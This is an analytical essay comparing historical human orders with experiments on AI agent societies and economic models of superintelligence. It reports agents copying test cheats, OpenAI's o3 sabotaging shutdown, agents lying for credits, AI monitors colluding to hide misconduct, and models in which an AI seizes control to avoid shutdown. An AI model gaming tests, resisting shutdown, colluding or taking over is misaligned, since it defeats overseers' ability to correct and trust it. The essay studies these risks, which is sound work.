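### Making false reports costly

Under the simplest rule, an agent could report another without evidence or risk, whereas an Icelander who sued a neighbour needed witnesses or a panel willing to believe him. Ye and Steinhardt tried four other rules, all of which used a very small language model to check reports. The table gives their results for the badly trained agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means roughly that the platform removed twice as large a share of the rule-breakers as of the rule-followers.

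| What happens after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The platform removes the accused at once** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **It checks the report first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **It checks, and removes the accuser if the report is false** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **It weighs reports by the accuser's reliability** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **It does the same, with escalating penalties for false reports** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

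Removing false accusers did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents and the checker both sometimes made mistakes. Such a harsh penalty works well if nearly every false report is malicious. When prompts told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system, it was the best rule, scoring 6.83 among the chatbots against 1.83 for escalating penalties.

The reliability score is a gentler remedy. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones has a score of

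(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the scores behind the reports against an agent and checks that agent only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent that has often lied needs support from others.

An agent can get round this by mixing true reports with false ones. After five of each, its score is 7/13, or 0.54, and two reports at that score still trigger a check. Escalating penalties make each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, five false reports count as 45. The agent's score then falls to 7/53, or 0.13, and it takes six reports at that score to trigger a check. Enga villagers did something similar when they gave repeat offenders less and less help with compensation.

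Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best rule removed half as many good agents as the simplest one while removing the same share of bad agents. It also needed less checking than the second rule, by 24% in advertising and 37% among the chatbots. In some settings it was slower to remove bad agents, because a liar only lost influence and stayed until someone else reported it.

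These results depend on the checker. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a clever agent might learn to fool it, but they did not test this. They also used only populations in which half the agents were good and half were bad, so the scores could be quite different where bad agents are rare or in the majority.

### Will agents pay to punish?

The agents gave up nothing by reporting, and the platform did the punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would punish at their own expense. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared a pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in, so each agent earned more by keeping its tokens, even though the group earned the most when everyone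 contributed everything.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment. The human figure for choosing the group with sanctions comes from the final rounds.

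| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | Nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

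The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing by saying this maximised its own payoff. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. That seems right, but their title is stronger than the figures support, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder. Its high-effort result comes from a single run, and all these models are now old.

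The models also relied on rewards much more than people did. This could be sensible, since a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. The high-effort o3-mini agents, which punished most, each earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. But rewards may not restrain an agent that gains more by taking from the group than the others are willing to give it in rewards.

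The experimenters shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular offender. The game therefore lacked most of what restrained merchants and feuding families.

Small models may not punish the right targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in a similar game and found that agents who contributed more received more punishment. Agents also barely increased their punishment of others after being punished themselves. An agent that never retaliates cannot start a feud, but it also cannot use the threat of one to deter others. A program converted the agents' free-text answers into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

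There is some evidence that agents can use reputations when they have them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes research in which gossip sustained cooperation among self-interested agents that read one another's messages before deciding how to act.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from information about other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

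In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Vaid also showed agents the same code with different labels. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

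Vaid suggests that the label matters because an accepted cheat acts as permission. The cheat also shows agents a method that works, which explains why many copied a cheat even after a rejection. Villagers and merchants face a milder version of this problem, because news of a fraud warns honest people but may also show others how to commit one.

Honest agents could greatly limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

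Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. A few aggressors can similarly frighten peaceful people into attacking, but these agents were copying their neighbours, not defending themselves. On a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

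The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is a poor basis for ranking the models.

An agent that cheated in these experiments took nothing from the others, and they had no way to punish it. The results are therefore good evidence of how quickly agents can abandon a rule someone else gave them, but not of how well they would defend a rule that protects them from one another.

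### From robbery to a single ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues put nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world where food and land were scarce. Each agent ate one unit of food a day and chose whether to farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbed agent could resist or submit, and if it submitted, it could expect protection against other robbers.

Dai and colleagues' AI agents began by robbing one another and ended up under one ruler, as Hobbes would have predicted. This took 21 days in the run the paper describes most fully. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before a single ruler emerged to less than 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

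The rules of the simulation explain much of this result. Submission was permanent, and a subordinate could not refuse when its superior robbed it. If the superior later submitted to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. The number of independent agents could therefore only fall, and eight submissions were enough to put everyone under one ruler. The agents had no way to leave a superior, as an Icelandic farmer could leave his chieftain, or to remove one, as a pirate crew could vote out its captain.

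The ruler did not need to be especially strong. Under the simulation's formula, the strongest of nine typical agents would beat the weakest in only about 64% of fights. The low rate of robbery is a poor measure of how well the ruler treated its subjects, because with nine agents acting equally often, the robberies of a ruler that robbed somebody every day would make up only 11% of all actions.

The prompts also shaped the result. Dai and colleagues instructed the agents to be self-interested and to want survival, peace and status, and they attribute the complete absence of donations to these instructions. GPT-3.5's training text very probably included Hobbes's argument and many summaries of it, so the model may partly have been reproducing that argument. The experiments did not establish how much of the result came from the training text and how much from the agents' own experience.

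Dai and colleagues changed the size of the group, the agents' memories and their personalities, and consider the result robust. But when they restricted the model to its more probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist, and a ruler took longer to emerge or never did. When agents could remember only one day, a ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, found that a prompt's wording can strongly affect whether one agent attacks another. They placed two agents side by side with little energy and no way to get more except by attacking each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either wording, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. The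 percentages appear to come from only six trials for each model and wording, so the exact figures are unreliable, but GPT-4o's change is large.

Some newer simulations guide their agents more openly. *MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) describes a system that plans a path for its agents to fit the research question and constrains them with laws, morals and customs. If a ruler emerged in such a simulation, it would be hard to tell how much of this came from the agents themselves.

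*PAVE* (2026) reviews research in which groups with elected leaders did better and survived longer than groups without them. This suggests that leaders can help agents coordinate, but the experimenters had already designed the office to which the leaders were elected. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that there has been little research on how authority develops among agents over long periods.

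### Societies that run for days

In one of the longer experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company Emergence AI ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents needed energy to stay alive and had more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing, punching and burning down buildings. The rules banned such acts, but the software allowed them. Agents could also pass laws, punish one another or delete a member if 70% of the voters agreed.

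| Model | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | Crimes rose steadily throughout |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | Few crimes, no votes and little coordination |
| **All four models together** | 3 | 237 crimes, which levelled off after a rapid rise |

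Survival is a poor measure of order here, because agents died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to delete them. A punch could not kill, so the Gemini agents could fight for two weeks without losing anyone. The peaceful Claude world also had more proven lies than any other. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by saying it had none when it had some.

In the mixed world, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while a third committed only three. Violations made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6% in the world where every agent used Grok. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents and the figures come from one run. The researchers ran each world several times and say the general pattern held, though the numbers varied. They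 used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

A right to expel members is useful only if the other members will use it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and wrote their own laws as short computer programs. When there were too few fish to keep all five alive, the agents readily drafted laws that removed members but almost never passed them. Ye and Steinhardt's simplest rule made expulsion too easy, since a single accuser could remove anyone.

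### The platform as sovereign

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents. In their view, such a society needs a large population of agents with their own objectives and real autonomy, and shared rules set by the system or platform that hosts them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a post reflects an agent's own decisions or a user's instructions.

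Their requirement of shared rules is reasonable for studying online platforms, but it leaves out the situation that worried Hobbes. They say that agents who meet on the open internet without common rules or a way of settling disputes do not form a society. An experiment that meets their definition therefore starts with something close to a sovereign.

In all the experiments above, the platform acts as a sovereign. It controls who each agent is, what the agent can do and what happens when it breaks a rule. An Icelandic outlaw with enough armed friends could stay on his farm, but an agent removed by Ye and Steinhardt's platform could not fight back or return under another name. Where agents could rob or attack, the software determined who won and transferred the loot. No agent could seize the computers that ran the simulation or defend resources against the people who controlled it.

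It is also unclear what a penalty means to an agent. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that language-model agents have nothing at stake, so experiments with them cannot reproduce cooperation or punishment among parties with interests of their own. This is too sweeping if the aim is to predict what agents will do on a platform, since false reports remove honest competitors whether or not the agents filing them have anything at stake. The objection is stronger against conclusions about deterrence, because a threat restrains an agent only if the agent acts to avoid the loss, and the experiments with prompts show that a few words can change whether it does.

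Researchers could test conditions closer to anarchy by letting agents establish a set of rules and then switching off the platform's penalties. None of the studies of authority and sanctions that *PAVE* reviews withdrew enforcement partway through to see whether compliance would recover.

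## What do the human cases suggest about AI agents that no authority can overpower?

Nobody has observed AI agents that no company, government or other agent could overpower. In the experiments so far, the platform was always in charge. Predictions about agents beyond anyone's control are therefore extrapolations, either from human history or from models that assume what the agents want, but the human cases suggest which conditions to look for. The first two columns of the table summarise them, and the last two are extrapolation.

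| What sustained order | A human example | What could weaken it among AI agents | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting identity** | Merchants could avoid an agent they knew had cheated | Copying, merging and new names | Property or deposits tied to one name |
| **Observable conduct** | Ranchers knew whose cow had strayed | Reasoning that outsiders cannot interpret | Inspection of code |
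| **Repeated dealing** | Old ranching families planned to stay | Agents that exist for a single task | Agents with no natural lifespan |
| **Rough equality** | A pirate captain could not fight 80 armed men | One agent growing much faster than the rest | Alliances among the weaker ones |
| **Costly fighting** | Both families in a feud could lose men | Backups that survive a defeat | Dependence on the same power stations and chip factories |
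| **A usable sanction** | Crews marooned thieves | Other copies that carry on after one is deleted | Penalties aimed at money and computing power |

### Which agent did it?

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with an invented case. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and enlists some small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist. An agent with the assistant's name approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. A medieval Icelander had to know whom to summon before he could bring a case, and the contractor does not know.

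A victim might want to know which human is responsible for an act, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, or which AI agent did it, which they call "thick" identity. Thick identity picks out an agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could influence. Thin identity is of limited use without a sovereign, because somebody still has to make the human pay, and the human may not control the agent.

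Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate thick identity. Whenever either twin does wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property before anyone can seize it. Deterrence requires punishing Betty alone in the first case and both twins in the second.

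Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair, and a little evidence suggests that some resemble the second. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy and they would never run again. They may value the survival of their copies, but the wording also made the shutdown sound more serious. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports of a recent incident in which AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The threat of deletion would do little to deter such agents.

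### Outlawing an agent that can copy itself

An Icelandic outlaw had only one body, so killing him stopped him permanently. An AI agent that can copy itself is harder to punish. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gained 2 once and lost 2 in every later round, so a player stayed honest if it valued the next round at least half as much as the current one. Suppose an agent runs 100 copies with the same goals, each dealing with a different partner. If the partners shun only the copy that cheated, and the agent can replace that copy under a new name, cheating loses the agent nothing in later rounds.

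If the partners instead shun all 100 copies, a single act of cheating gains the copies 2 and loses them 200 in every later round. Even an agent that gives the next round a weight of only 0.01 would then stay honest. But if all the copies cheated in the same round, they would gain 200 at once and lose 200 in each later round, which brings the required weight back to 1/2. Group liability could therefore be very good at preventing isolated offences by copies, but no better than ordinary punishment at preventing a coordinated betrayal.

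Under group liability, Nuer relatives had reason to restrain one another because each had something of his own to lose. Copies of an AI agent that share all their goals have no separate interests, so they would restrain one another only when an offence seemed likely to harm those shared goals. Copies with goals of their own would be more like relatives. They might police one another unusually well, since each could guess what another would do by asking what it would do itself. But outsiders would have to decide how much a copy must change before it is no longer liable for what the others do.

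An agent that owes compensation could also try to escape the debt by merging with one that owes nothing. Other agents could adopt the rule that a merged agent inherits all the debts of its parts. This would discourage agents from merging with a known offender, but it works only if the others can tell that a merger has happened.

Arbel and colleagues' remedy is to attach identity to property through an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. It could hold money, make contracts and pay damages, and each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so they would have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and disappear. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent that a fine can deter.

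An A-corp resembles the Somali groups whose members agree to pay compensation together, except that it depends on the state. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough AIs or owners to adopt the arrangement voluntarily. A court must also be able to take the company's property, and an AI that no court could overpower would keep it. But other agents strong enough to cut off that AI's supplies could still use the idea of targeting an agent's resources rather than any one copy of it.

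### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents may be easier to trust than people in one respect, because another agent might be able to inspect how they make decisions. Researchers study this possibility with games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative example to 1984.

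Suppose each player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, 5 for cheating a cooperator) submits a program with a single instruction: cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3.

If one player switches to a program that always cheats, the other program detects the difference and cheats too. The switch lowers that player's payoff from 3 to 1, and no other program that behaves differently would do better. Cooperation is therefore self-enforcing even if the players meet only once and don't care about the future. It doesn't depend on reputations or on bystanders punishing cheaters.

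The arrangement is fragile, though. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two versions of the same program will cheat each other if they are written slightly differently. One solution is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Earlier researchers proved that two such programs do cooperate, despite the apparent circularity, if they can search through long enough proofs. But it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

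Another solution is for each program to simulate the other. In one version, a program cooperates one time in ten without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, a simulation may start a further simulation, but the chain is ten programs long on average and ends in cooperation. A program that always cheats would get 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. This method works even when nobody can interpret the programs, as long as each program can run the other.

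Real agents will usually know only part of one another's code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Greater transparency also led to more cooperation when programs that earned more spread. However, transparency does not guarantee honesty. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs, and some of the strategies were deceptive.

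All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that acts. The rules of a game guarantee this, but two AIs that no authority could overpower would have to check it themselves, since either could show a harmless program and run another, or change its program after the inspection. To check, each might need access to the other's computers, which would also make those computers easier to attack. Handing over a full copy for simulation is dangerous too, because a rival could search the copy for weaknesses. These points are extrapolations, but they suggest that inspection will work best between agents that already have some protection against each other.

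### Can smart contracts replace an enforcer?

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger, usually a blockchain, that moves digital assets when certain conditions hold. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, so the parties do not have to trust any single computer, and the contract appears to be enforced without a sovereign.

For example, suppose two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma each lock up a deposit of 3, and the contract gives a cheat's deposit to the victim. If its partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by cheating. If its partner cheats, the agent gets 0 + 3 = 3 by cooperating and 1 by cheating, because the two deposits cancel out. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even if they meet only once.

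But the contract can act only on what it can detect. It can check whether a digital payment arrived, but somebody has to report whether a cargo was damaged, and that person may lie. It also controls only the assets that the agents locked up. A deposit of 3 will not deter an agent that can gain 50 by seizing its partner's warehouse, and the contract cannot recover the warehouse. Finally, the ledger runs on physical machines, and an agent strong enough to take over most of them could change the record or shut others out. These limits are an inference from what the contracts control, and nobody has tested them on powerful AI agents.

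*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which AI agents from different owners write their laws as smart contracts. Humans write the foundational contracts, and the agents cannot change them. Every agent also has a responsible human owner who receives the penalties and rewards for what it does, which Ruan and Zhang say connects the agents to existing legal and social systems. Their proposal therefore has a state in the background, as the ranchers of Shasta County did. Smart contracts could make many ordinary dealings between agents honest, but they do not stop a party strong enough to take what it wants by force.

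### Thompson's superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, the economist who studied the mafia's courts, asks how such a party would treat people. He imagines an AI far more capable than humans that gives no weight to their welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He considers four situations. The numbers below are invented to fit his formulas.

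In the first situation, humans can still punish the AI. It prefers stealing to trading, but prefers trading to stealing and being punished. It therefore trades if it expects humans to carry out the punishment. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, the threat is credible. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, the AI knows they will let it steal.

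In the second, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose the AI gets 10 by stealing everything in one round. People then flee, and it gets only 2 in each later round. If it takes less, people stay and it gets 6 every round. By holding back, it gives up 4 now and gains 4 in every later round, so it will do so if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

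In the third situation, people have nowhere to go. The same condition applies, but the AI's income falls after a theft because people lose the means or the will to produce. A patient AI will tax them but leave them enough to keep working, much like Olson's stationary bandit. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, but expects a patient slave-owner to keep its workers healthy and avoid pointless cruelty. He also expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed, as a safety measure, designing AIs to care only about the short term. Thompson therefore warns that this could backfire.

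In the last situation, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. If people have produced a surplus, it will steal it. But they can decide to produce only what they need to live, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 3 to the AI after subtracting what it pays, and it could get 2 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if waiting for the zinc reduces its value by no more than a third. (Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, but if the AI agrees to pay, his model gives people the same payoff as ordinary trade.)

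He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no way out, and the AI is short-sighted.

The four situations help distinguish kinds of protection that people often confuse. The fourth is the least convincing as a source of safety. Thompson based it on Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa, and the AI in it can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it cannot use threats to make them produce more. A superintelligence that could find everyone who refused to work would have little reason to pay people for their work.

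### What if the AI does not need people?

Thompson's argument about patience holds only if the AI earns more by leaving people productive than by taking everything they have. In the example, taking moderately earned 6 a round, and each round after a theft earned only 2. Now suppose the AI can put machines on the land it seizes and earn 7 a round. It would then get 10 immediately and 7 in every later round, instead of 6 throughout. Patience would not restrain it, however great, just as it did not restrain Gunning's giant.

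Thompson replies in a footnote that even an AI better than people at everything could gain from their work. Its computing power might have more valuable uses than making zinc, so it would leave the zinc to them. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, is a good reason to think that people's labour would be worth something, but not that it would be worth the resources needed to keep them alive. Suppose a person on a plot of land produces 10 units a day and needs 4 to live, which leaves at most 6 for the AI. If a machine on the same plot could produce 8 after its own upkeep, the AI would gain at least 2 a day by replacing the person.

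*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with an analogy from ecology. Because companies are designing AI to do what people do, it compares AI to an invasive species that competes with a native one for the same niche. The native species may decline or die out even though nothing set out to destroy it. Bengio and colleagues think this is a better comparison than predator and prey, because a predator needs its prey to survive and so can't hunt it to extinction without endangering itself.

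Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods but harms people as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, because they would be willing to pay more the greater the harm. If pollution saves the AI 5 and costs people 50, both sides gain from any payment between those amounts. But people must have something the AI wants and cannot take, and a self-sufficient AI may want nothing they have. Someone would also have to enforce the deal.

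A different model suggests that patience can be dangerous. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an AI that earns a steady reward but that humans may shut down in any round. It can end this risk by seizing control, at a one-time cost. Suppose it earns 1 a round, faces a 1% risk of shutdown each round, and values each round at 0.99 times the one before. Accepting human control is then worth about 50 to it, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, so it will seize control if the cost is below about 49. If it values each round at only 0.9 times the one before, it would not seize control even at no cost, because the future gain would not make up for the round's reward it would lose.

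Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make it look more attractive than it is. He and Thompson disagree mainly because they assume different sources of income for the AI. Thompson's AI lives on what people produce, so a patient one protects them. Saklakov's AI earns its own reward and people can only interrupt it, so a patient one has more to gain by removing the threat of interruption. Whether patience protects people therefore depends on whether the AI still needs them.

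### Would an early agreement last?

People might try to make a deal with AIs while each side still needs or fears the other. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a deal is possible, but expect an AI bent on preserving itself to keep the deal only until it could take over. They argue that peace is stable when each side knows the other can destroy it. That protection disappears if one side finds a reliable way to destroy the other.

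Simply expecting this can start a war. Suppose that people and an AI share 100 units a year for ten years. A war would cut the total to 80 a year and give all of it to the winner. This year each side has an even chance of winning, but from next year the AI would win nine times out of ten. If people fight now, they can expect 40 a year, or 400 over the decade. If they wait, a war would be worth only 8 a year to them, so the AI need not give them more than that. Even if it gave them everything this year, peace would bring them only 100 + 9 × 8 = 172.

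Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to share equally, since people would then get 500 and there would be no war. But it cannot make that promise credible, and if it expects an attack, it has a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same danger, in which each side might want to attack first although both would prefer to cooperate. The paper also notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each go to war expecting to win. The same uncertainty could arise between people and AIs, or between rival AIs. It would upset the kind of balance that kept all three lords alive in the earlier example, which depended on their knowing one another's strength.

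One agent can also end a balance of power without fighting, by growing faster than the others. If two AIs start out equally strong, but one doubles its resources every six months and the other every year, the first will be eight times as strong after three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim resources in space before anyone else. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first to build industry elsewhere could come to dominate the rest without attacking them. Icelandic chieftains likewise acquired additional chieftaincies by buying or inheriting them, which a rule against violence would not have prevented.

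An agreement would therefore have to limit the growth or divide its proceeds, and let others act on a breach while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that clear international rules on space would make such intervention more likely. They also argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI starts improving very rapidly. AI could help negotiate them. Two AI delegates could exchange secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except its terms.

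Letting others inspect its code might also make an AI's promises more credible, if it could show that its later versions would keep them too. But an AI that had become much more powerful than the others could replace the program that made the promise, and the others could no longer punish it. The agreement would then no longer be self-enforcing. It would last only if the AI's goals still favored keeping it, so people's protection would depend on those goals. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should either not build superintelligent agents or first find out how to make them safe.

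### Members, customers or outsiders?

Even if AI agents kept the peace among themselves, people might not benefit. Pirates kept order on board to rob outsiders, and Nuer limits on killing did not cover raids on foreigners. The human cases suggest that an order protects those who can punish its members for harming them, or who have allies that can.

People could be members of an order among AIs as long as the AIs depended on them, for example to make chips, repair machines and run power stations. They could withhold that work as a sanction, though better robots would make the sanction weaker. People would also be at a disadvantage if the AIs based their trust on reading code, because nobody can inspect a human brain in the same way.

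The transparency that helps AIs trust each other could also help them act against people. Peace between human groups can also harm outsiders, as in El Salvador, where murders fell but extortion rose when the gangs made peace. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between AIs mainly because they worry about collusion. Some safety methods use one AI to check another, and they fail if the two agree to hide each other's misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much agents can learn about one another. But keeping AIs ignorant of each other might make war between them more likely, even if it prevents collusion.

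People might instead be customers who pay for protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes an America after 2040 in which cities have become private companies with their own AI-run security. People who stay outside risk attacks by roving militias, and only the rich can safely travel far. The forecast is speculative and its protectors are human-owned companies, but it shows the main weakness of being a customer, which is that protection depends on being able to pay. Customers are also safer if they can leave, but Thompson accepts that rival AIs could collude and remove that option. If people's work were also worth little, they would have neither money nor an alternative, and would effectively be outsiders.

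People might also take part through AI agents that represented them, much as Icelandic farmers relied on chieftains. An agent that other AIs had reason to respect could enforce claims for a person too weak to enforce them alone, but only while the agent remained loyal. Someone whose agent turned against them would have no more protection than an Icelandic servant whose master beat him.
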